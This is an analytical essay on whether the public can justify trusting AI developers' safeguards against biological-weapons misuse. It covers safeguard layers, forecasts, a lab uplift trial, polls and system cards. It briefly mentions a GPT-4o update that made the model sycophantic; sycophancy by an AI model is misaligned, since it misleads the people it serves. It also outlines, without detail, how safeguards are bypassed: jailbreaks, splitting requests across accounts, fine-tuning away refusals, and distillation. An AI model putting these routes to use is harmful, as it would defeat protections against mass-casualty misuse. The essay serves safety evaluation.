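# Transparency mechanisms that can justify public trust in AI misuse safeguards

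## What misuse safeguards are and what would justify trusting them

A misuse safeguard is a measure an AI developer takes to keep users from getting seriously harmful help from its model. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which will explain a laboratory technique or write a program for almost anyone who asks. Developers guard against several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, but much of the public debate is about biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

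The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out nine processes that a company's safety policy might contain. One was preventing and monitoring misuse, and the government added that independent evaluators could help verify companies' claims. Three years later, the leading companies have built misuse safeguards and say that they work. Whether outsiders have good reason to believe them depends on what the safeguards are and who can see them working.

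### The layers on a hosted model

Developers host most of their strongest models, which means the models run on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore intervene at several points between a request and an answer.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Developers collect examples of these requests, pair them with suitable refusals, and train the model to imitate the pairs. They then have people compare alternative answers and use those preferences as a reward signal in further training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey by an industry body of AI developers, identifies both steps as common to the safety frameworks of all the Forum's member firms. These frameworks are published policies that set out which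 safeguards a developer will apply and when. Refusal training changes the model's behavior but does not remove its knowledge. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, can still bring that knowledge out.

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that read what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one. When the classifier on Claude Fable 5 detects a forbidden biology request, the system hands it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Anthropic's staff write rules separating allowed from forbidden content, produce training examples from them, and set the boundary to include a "safety margin" of material that is very probably innocent. At launch this margin was so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed it and reported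 about 85% fewer requests handed to Opus 5 in its own testing, though virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still go there.

The boundary is hard to draw because good and bad uses look alike. For example, a maker of live vaccines has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A classifier can err by blocking a harmless request or by missing a harmful one. A doctor whose question goes to the weaker model notices the first error and complains, but the public sees no trace of the second. The 85% figure concerns harmless requests that were blocked. In its announcement, Anthropic gives no figure for missed harmful requests, saying only that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

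A patient attacker can also break a project into steps that each look innocent, or spread them over several accounts. Developers therefore monitor accounts over time for patterns such as repeated probing, and suspend or ban the ones that look dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that it is hard to define abuse without flagging ordinary research or intruding on privacy. Developers also look for evidence outside their own logs. Anthropic, for example, pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, and offers bounties for reports of universal jailbreaks. Customers' demands for privacy can limit what developers see. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a scheme in which business customers will keep their records on their own cloud storage and by default do any human review themselves, so some of the evidence of misuse will be held by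 neither the developer nor the public.

Vetted access lets biologists do legitimate work that these safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic sells the same model under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks high-risk biology, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* shows what vetting can involve. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They must also attest to controls against misuse by insiders and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end their access at its sole discretion. Vetting can still fail, most obviously when someone applies with a stolen identity.

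No developer claims that any single layer is enough. The case for stacking layers is that an attacker must beat them all. Two layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through only 1%, provided they fail independently, a condition the Forum stresses. If the same way of disguising a request fools both the model and the classifier, the second layer adds much less protection than the 1% figure implies.

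### What happens when the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run a private copy without the developer's classifiers. Users don't have to apply for access, and the developer has no account to ban. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the user can undo it by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples.

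Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering it from the training data, or try to remove it after training, which researchers call unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may reverse unlearning with relatively modest effort. Developers struggle to filter out every dangerous passage without losing useful biology, and a model can sometimes infer the missing information from harmless text. Anyone with a copy of the model can also train the missing material back in. Some of these measures may make misuse harder, but none is reliable, because the people they are meant to stop control the machines the model runs on, and the developer cannot recall their copies.

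A weaker version of the problem affects hosted models. In distillation, someone trains a new model on answers collected from an existing one, often through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic treats this as a safety risk because the copied abilities can then reach the public without adequate safeguards. So a company's claim that its safeguards work applies, at most, to its own hosted service.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look

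Justified trust in a misuse safeguard depends on knowing how often a skilled attacker succeeds after hundreds of attempts, and how much the model could help that attacker with its safeguards off. Watching a chatbot refuse a dangerous question, which anyone can do, shows very little. The developer holds the relevant records and the unprotected version of the model. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and engages the external evaluators itself.

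The developer also has a conflict of interest, since a favourable account lets it release and sell the model. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Even an honest developer can miss faults. According to the same article, OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made its model GPT-4o sycophantic, which outside experts might have spotted.

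Some evidence about misuse safeguards is dangerous in itself, so publishing everything is not the obvious solution it might be for most products. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk of spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The summary of Bostrom's typology in *Types of information hazards* distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough without the details, and attention hazards, where the harm comes from drawing attention to something already known. A complete report on a test of biology safeguards could contain all three. It might print the jailbreak that worked and the correct answers to the test questions, and it would show which stage of weapons work the model helps with most.

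Developers therefore have a sound reason to withhold some information, as Anthropic did when it published its August 2026 risk report with redactions. But a developer could give the same reason for hiding a passage that is merely embarrassing, and readers who see only the redacted version cannot tell the difference. Someone with permission to read the full text has to check the redactions, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe that person.

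### Trust and trustworthiness

In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate is endlessly about trust and hardly ever about trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that one party gives or withholds, while trustworthiness is a quality of the other party, and above all of its particular claims and commitments. People often misplace trust, as when investors gave billions to Bernard Madoff, or withhold it without good reason, as when parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease.

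Polls are of limited help because they measure trust rather than trustworthiness. O'Neill cites a 2007 British survey in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures describe attitudes to whole professions and give nobody a reason to believe a particular doctor. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure because untrustworthy parties have to hide their untrustworthiness, since a swindle that everyone can detect fails. People need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation that bears on the claim at hand. In O'Neill's view, an audit that wins trust for the untrustworthy is not worth having.

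This counts against a common argument for openness, made by the UK government in 2023, that transparency can increase public trust. More trust is the wrong result if the developer's safeguards are poor. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpted from her BBC Reith Lectures, also argued that transparency destroys secrecy without necessarily limiting deception, and that people who know they will be quoted may "massage the truth". She favoured active checking and, where the material is too specialised for most people, independent judgement by those with the time and experience to assess it.

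Relying on a checker means the public must trust the checker. O'Neill accepts this. She sees no complete answer to who guards the guardians, and adds that people who have proof do not need trust at all. But each added check can still leave people better off, because a checker that has no stake in the result and whose record others can examine is easier to judge than a company assessing its own product.

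Trust in safeguards is justified when it rests on evidence that would probably have looked different if the safeguards were inadequate. A developer's long, reassuring report does not justify trust if a developer with bad safeguards would have issued the same report, even if the first developer's safeguards happen to be good.

### How far a favourable report should move belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this test exact. Write A for "the safeguards are adequate" and F for "the report is favourable". Then

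$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(F \mid A)\,P(A) + P(F \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Adequate safeguards get a favourable report 95% of the time, whoever writes it. If the developer writes the report, inadequate safeguards also get a favourable one 80% of the time. A favourable report should then raise the reader's belief to 0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5), or about 54%. If an independent checker writes the report and passes inadequate safeguards only 20% of the time, a favourable report should raise that belief to about 83%.

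| Illustrative case | Belief before | After a favourable result | After an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | 50% | 54% | 20% |
| Independent check | 50% | 83% | 6% |
| Developer's own report, sceptical reader | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| Independent check, sceptical reader | 20% | 54% | 2% |

The results depend almost entirely on the rate at which inadequate safeguards pass. Raising the rate at which adequate safeguards pass from 95% to 100% would lift the first result only from 54% to 56%. Inadequate safeguards can pass 80% of the time without anyone lying. A developer that tests its classifier against unimaginative attackers will find few failures and report that in good faith. O'Neill is right that deceit is morally worse than an honest mistake, but both weaken a favourable report in the same way as evidence that the safeguards hold.

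The sum also shows why many reassuring documents can provide little more evidence than one. If ten reports rest on the same in-house tests, a flaw in those tests will tend to make all ten wrong. O'Neill compares this to buying extra copies of a newspaper, which doesn't make its story any more credible.

Nobody knows the true rates for any real developer. The example still helps compare mechanisms, because one can often tell which of two checks bad safeguards would be less likely to pass, even without being able to estimate either probability.

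### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

Four questions provide most of the inputs to the formula: what exactly is claimed, who checked it, what access they had, and what happens if the claim is false. The wording of the claim determines what A stands for. The checker's independence and access largely determine how often inadequate safeguards would pass, since a friendly examiner, or a strict one who sees only a summary, will miss a lot. Consequences matter because a developer that would lose something if its claim were false has reason to look harder before making it.

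For example, Anthropic states that it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, and that it treated the model as having "CB-1" capabilities. CB-1 is a capability threshold at which Anthropic says stronger safeguards are required. A model at this level could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The claim about protections only compares the two models, so it could be true even if those protections were poor. Anthropic bases it on its own assessments, so the checker had full access but also a direct interest in the outcome.

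If the statement is false, any consequence for the developer would have to come from a law, a contract or a loss of customers. Developers do specify consequences when they rely on other people's statements. For example, a laboratory that gives false information on OpenAI's application form for biology access commits a material breach of contract, and OpenAI may end its access without a refund.

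## Biological threats from AI: expert estimates and public concern

The importance of a developer's biology safeguards depends partly on how much its model raises the chance of a deadly epidemic. Weak safeguards do little harm if the model adds almost nothing to that chance, but they could lead to a great many deaths if it multiplies the chance. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the base rate of attempted, sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero. Experts on biological risk therefore have almost no past attacks to check their judgement against, whereas experts on cyberattacks have decades of breach reports.

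### What experts forecast in 2025

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which it called the largest study of expert views on biological risk from AI. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

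The researchers then repeated the question, assuming that AI had reached one of thirteen levels of ability. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Assuming AI had reached that level, the median expert's estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, which 57 virologists helped develop, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

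Most of the experts expected AI to reach these levels between 2030 and 2040, but it reached at least one much earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare models with virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top performers by April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The institute adds in its summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that models had probably also reached a second listed ability, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

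A later survey gives some reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5% a year, even though the condition attached to that number has come true. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the test. The median answer was again 0.3%, although the event had been widened slightly to include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels contained different people, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the experts in the first study were partly reacting to how impressive the test result sounded in advance. Someone who hears that a model will outscore virologists may imagine that it will also do many other things well, and may worry less when the model arrives and doesn't do them.

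The same study contains the best-known estimate of how much safeguards reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. Under that assumption, the median forecast of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed a set of protective measures. On these medians, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

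The forecast drop to 0.4% depends on a combination of measures. The experts had to assume that the most capable models kept their weights private, that developers had put safeguards against jailbreaks in place, and that major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The published summary does not show how much of the drop is due to the developers. The first assumption also does not hold today, since anyone can download some fairly capable models. Most importantly, the experts were considering hypothetical measures. Their forecast is a reason to think that good safeguards would prevent a lot of harm, and therefore that mistakenly trusting bad ones would be dangerous, but it is not evidence that any particular developer's safeguards are good.

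A second estimate, from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers only epidemics started by a lone terrorist. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and models also produced significant results in a study of operational risk, the paper estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic, so the severity assumption matters as much as the probability. The sixfold rise resembles the Forecasting Research Institute's fivefold one, but the agreement should not count for too much, because the paper's acknowledgements thank Bridget Williams and the institute for help in running a forecasting survey.

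### A trial in a real laboratory

Both estimates start from an assumption about how many more people could make a virus with AI's help. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tried to measure something close to that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

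For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals and an inventory that included irrelevant chemicals, but no protocols or teacher. Their tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The trial measured uplift, which is how much access to a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools available without it. Hong and colleagues found no uplift on the main outcome. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

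Some of the other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

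Participants' chat records help explain why the models did not help more. For growing cells, people could get usable step-by-step instructions. Assembling DNA required the model to analyse sequences and recommend specific fragments, and it often made mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the AI users came to think AI was helping them less, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

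How reassuring is the main result? So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By the researchers' own calculation it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Bayes' rule turns this into a change of belief. Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that AI has no effect or that it doubles the odds, and suppose that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Learning that the trial found no significant difference should move this reader to

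$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.64 \times 0.5} \approx 60\%$$

confidence in no effect. If the alternative is a tripling, the figure is about 78%. The AI group's slightly lower success rate adds a little to this, but the trial is much stronger evidence against an enormous effect than against a moderate one.

The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. The newest models it tested were GPT-5, which participants received about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they received four days before the end. Wrong DNA sequences were a major obstacle for participants, and Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology systems released since then make fewer such errors. People are also learning to use these tools better. Participants had four hours of chatbot training, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues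 therefore caution against treating the results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

However, the researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some of the work, and split it into separate tasks, so a participant who succeeded at everything would still have been a long way from being able to produce a weapon alone. The trial also did not include people with real experience, who might get much more out of a model than novices do.

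The trial also did not test misuse safeguards. The models ran without their safety classifiers because the aim was to learn how much help they could give. Low uplift would make the quality of the safeguards less urgent, but it would not show whether they work.

AI has a much larger measured effect on computer-based tasks than on hands-on work like this. *In silico* tasks are done on a screen, such as answering technical questions or planning a procedure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Some of the tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Part of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 may come from differences in the models and tasks, but laboratory skill that is hard to put into words is an obvious candidate for the rest. A developer that reports only its model's results on written tests therefore leaves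 out the hands-on work where the measured effect is smaller.

### How the forecasters did

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the trial before the results were known. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
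|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But by their estimates, AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists therefore overrated the novices far more than the models. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups are small and the differences between them noisy, and 17 virologists are too few to show whether subject experts or practised forecasters deserve more trust.

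These errors make the 2025 forecasts harder to rely on. Experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Because they underestimated AI in one case and overestimated it in the other, readers have no obvious direction in which to correct their numbers.

Learning the trial's result only slightly changed the forecasters' view of the larger danger. When 65 of them answered again three months after the first survey, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these forecasters, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. A small change seems reasonable because the trial had so little power to detect moderate effects. The forecast also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by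 trained scientists, which a trial of novices didn't directly test.

The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7% when Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a 2026 repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with only 5% of the internet group. Few expected this result. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Given how similar forecasters did on the virology test, repeating the trial would be more useful than collecting another round of predictions.

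The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial, and seeing others' answers can make people converge without making them more accurate. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a similar split in an earlier forecasting tournament, where superforecasters generally gave lower figures for catastrophic biological risks than specialists did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which is based on a workshop, concludes that even the human baseline is uncertain because groups of experts diverge.

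### Why the 12% figures measure something else

A much higher estimate has circulated since the summer of 2026. It comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 AI experts that covered 24 kinds of risk. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading each other's reasons. For "weapons and cyberattacks", the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was 21% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The figures for a second category, "dangerous capabilities", were almost identical.

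Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cited both 12% figures in an article about AI leaders' fear of a killer pathogen, but neither figure is for a category that is mainly about biology. Readers could easily mistake the figures for the probability of an AI-made pandemic. They might also add the two together, although the categories overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would occur.

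| | Forecasting Research Institute (2025) | Delphi study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | People, by any means, with or without AI | AI used for cyberattacks, weapons of any kind or mass harm |
| Harm | An epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale |
| Period | One year, 2028 | Five years, to late 2030 |
| Respondents | Experts in biology and biosecurity | Experts in AI |
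| Figure reported | Median | Mean |

Some of these differences are easy to adjust for. Over five years, a risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5%, and 1.5% a year to about 7%, which closes part of the gap. The definition of harm is a bigger obstacle, because a cyberattack that destroyed $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the other. A figure for epidemics can't be extracted from the total.

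The choice of average matters too. If nine experts put a risk at 0.3% and a tenth puts it at 20%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.3%. Opinions on biological risk are similarly skewed, so one panel's mean will tend to be well above another's median even when the two panels hold the same views.

There are also reasons to doubt the Delphi figures themselves. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with mitigations. They had to divide their probability among five levels of severity, and people offered several options may assign some probability to each. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They deliberately left "pragmatic" measures undefined, so the fall from 21% to 12% cannot show what the experts thought of any particular safeguard. The study is more useful for comparing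 risks, and "weapons and cyberattacks" ranked at or near the top by most measures.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey of current and former US national security officials and other professionals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the survey. Among respondents to a section for experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 70% expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapon development within three years, and 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so. That section had 25 respondents, so each person accounts for about four percentage points, and "meaningfully" could cover anything from a small rise to the fivefold one above.

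### What pollsters have asked the public

A much-quoted figure for public concern comes from *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by Demand Progress, an American advocacy group. The polling firm Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 US adults online for the group in September 2025. It asked whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous", giving as examples developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, and blackmailing users. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

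The 63% is good evidence that most Americans think AI has dangerous uses, but it cannot show how many expect a biological attack. The question was whether AI *could* be used dangerously. A person who worried about blackmail and had never thought about biology would say yes, and so would most of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, including those who put the risk of an epidemic well below 1%.

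For *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, the AI Policy Institute, which also advocates on AI policy, asked American voters about an AI that could do medical research to extend people's lives but could also help create more powerful biological weapons and viruses. The institute reports that voters did not think the benefits outweighed the potential harms. Because the pollsters told voters that the AI had this dangerous ability, the answers show how voters would weigh the danger if it were real, but not whether they believe it is.

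Polls about biological threats tend to leave out AI. *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* (Lucas, 2026) reported a poll by a group called Defend Forgotten America in which 9% of Americans thought the country extremely prepared to respond to a biological threat, 44% thought it somewhat prepared, and about a third thought it not prepared at all. Other polls cover AI but not biology. *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (Semafor, 2025) describes a Gallup survey in which nearly nine in ten US adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the country within 20 years, but respondents could have been thinking of drones or hacking.

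*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It was conducted by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand action on AI risks. Surprisingly, respondents expected AI to have its greatest positive impact in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention". They also rated this area as less of a problem today than almost any other on the list.

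The public's apparent expectation that AI will improve biosecurity may not contradict experts' concern about misuse. Few people outside the field use the word "biosecurity", and anyone who lived through Covid-19 could reasonably take it to mean vaccines and early warning. People can believe that AI will help with the next natural pandemic and also that it could help a terrorist start one, as some experts do.

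### Is the public overanxious, or unaware?

People accuse the public of both panic and indifference about biological threats from AI, and can cite polls for either. One older American survey can seem to support both. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives the results of the survey, which predates ChatGPT and asked people to rate the likelihood and impact of fifteen global risks. Respondents gave "harmful consequences of synthetic biology" an average likelihood of 45%, which looks like panic compared with any expert forecast. But it looks like indifference compared with the public's other worries. Respondents gave high numbers to every risk, up to 69% for natural disasters, and 45% tied with harmful consequences of AI for the lowest of the fifteen.

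The second reading is the safer one. People who rarely estimate probabilities tend to choose the middle of the scale when they are unsure, so their rankings are more informative than their percentages. The claim that the public is overanxious is unconvincing because it depends on taking those percentages literally or on treating the 63% in the Demand Progress poll as a forecast. These polls also cannot show that the public's fears are proportionate, because none of the pollsters asked how likely an AI-enabled epidemic was, in a stated period and with a stated number of deaths, which is what the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts.

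Expert and public views of severity are also hard to compare. The expert forecasting questions specify the number of deaths, so the answers give only a likelihood. Respondents to the GovAI survey gave synthetic biology an average impact rating of 2.33, well below the 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction, a category that included biological weapons. The word "weapons" seems to have raised the rating more than the science did.

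The groups differ more clearly in how they prioritize risks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 72% of national security professionals put hostile misuse of AI, for instance to create biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats. Axios reports that almost every AI leader it asks in private names a deadly pathogen as their biggest worry. When Seismic asked members of the public to rank problems, they placed AI as a whole below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. In Travis M.'s survey, *What's scaring people about AI?*, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, and none of the top eight was about biology.

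Even here, the contrast between experts and the public depends on which experts are counted. Only 27% of the AI experts in the Delphi study put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns. This was the highest share for any risk, with disinformation close behind at 22%. Participants in Travis M.'s study did a similar task, choosing among dangers from AI, and their answers were closer to those of the Delphi experts than the headlines suggest. The views of weapons specialists and the heads of AI companies differ more from everyone else's.

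Calling the public "unaware" is partly right. Most people seem willing to agree that AI could help someone make a biological weapon when a pollster raises it, but few seem to think of it otherwise. The danger seems to have low salience, which is different from people having heard about it and dismissed it. The 20% who told Demand Progress they were unsure may be the closest these polls come to measuring unfamiliarity, though the question also asked about blackmail.

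Expert and public views on whether safeguards work are almost impossible to compare from this evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a strong set of measures would remove most of the added risk, but they were told to assume that the measures existed. National security professionals, asked about current and proposed measures, were not confident that these would match the risks. In the Demand Progress poll, 76% of adults said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, but people could hold that view whether or not they trusted existing safeguards. None of these pollsters asked the public how likely a company's safeguards were to stop someone trying to make a biological weapon, and no one asked the experts that about a named company.

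## Safety reports published by developers

None of those surveys asked about a named company's safeguards. The most detailed public claims about such safeguards come from the companies' own safety reports, which describe a model's risks and the developer's tests and safeguards. Developers usually call a report on one new model a system card or model card. Risk reports cover a company's models together and are published periodically. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages.

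### From framework to report

Safety reports follow from the developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas the company tracks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the two capability thresholds for this area. A model is "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human.

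OpenAI's staff test what a model can do and judge whether it has, or may have, reached a capability threshold. If so, the company applies stronger safeguards, and both staff and outside testers try to break them. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. In effect, they are judging the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

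Until 2025, developers could mostly argue that their models were too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon. But in May of that year, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level of uplift at which its framework required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It released the model with those protections, and the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that they met Anthropic's own standard. OpenAI later recalled that in June its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and that it set out how it would strengthen its safeguards. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

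These were the first reports in which the case for release depended on biological safeguards. A developer can show that a model lacks an ability by giving it a fair test that it fails. Showing that safeguards work is harder, because the developer has to argue that attackers who haven't tried yet will also fail.

### What OpenAI discloses about Astra and biology

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its system card is among the fullest recent accounts of one model's biology safeguards. The company ran four tests of the laboratory knowledge that it thinks novices lack. It set the baseline at roughly the 80th percentile of human experts for three of the tests, and used the experts' consensus answers for the fourth, which covered tacit knowledge (know-how gained by doing the work).

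| Test | Questions | OpenAI's mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column gives an upper bound on ability by counting refusals as correct, because a safety-trained model may well know an answer it refuses to give. This matters most for the tacit knowledge test, where the two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions and Astra passes only with the adjustment. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High, but noted that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful and that further laboratory studies could change this conclusion.

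This conclusion is fairly easy to believe. It requires OpenAI to add safeguards that will annoy more customers, and the company gains little by exaggerating, except perhaps some publicity. The decision that Astra is not Critical deserves much more scrutiny, because a mistake there would leave the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

OpenAI bases that decision on four other tests, and Astra fell short of the threshold on each. In one, the model had to predict how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses would enter cells from various mammals, using unpublished results from an academic laboratory. Its best score was 0.45, and the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI admits that the thresholds are difficult to set. For its three new tests, it set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one of these it also used a statistical baseline.

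All four tests concern the design of proteins or viruses. In its threat modelling, OpenAI names five bottlenecks that an expert would face: having creative ideas, designing something new, laboratory work, operations and laboratory automation. A model could do poorly at predicting the effects of mutations and still help greatly with the four bottlenecks other than design. OpenAI says it is expanding its tests to cover more routes to harm. It describes all these test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more.

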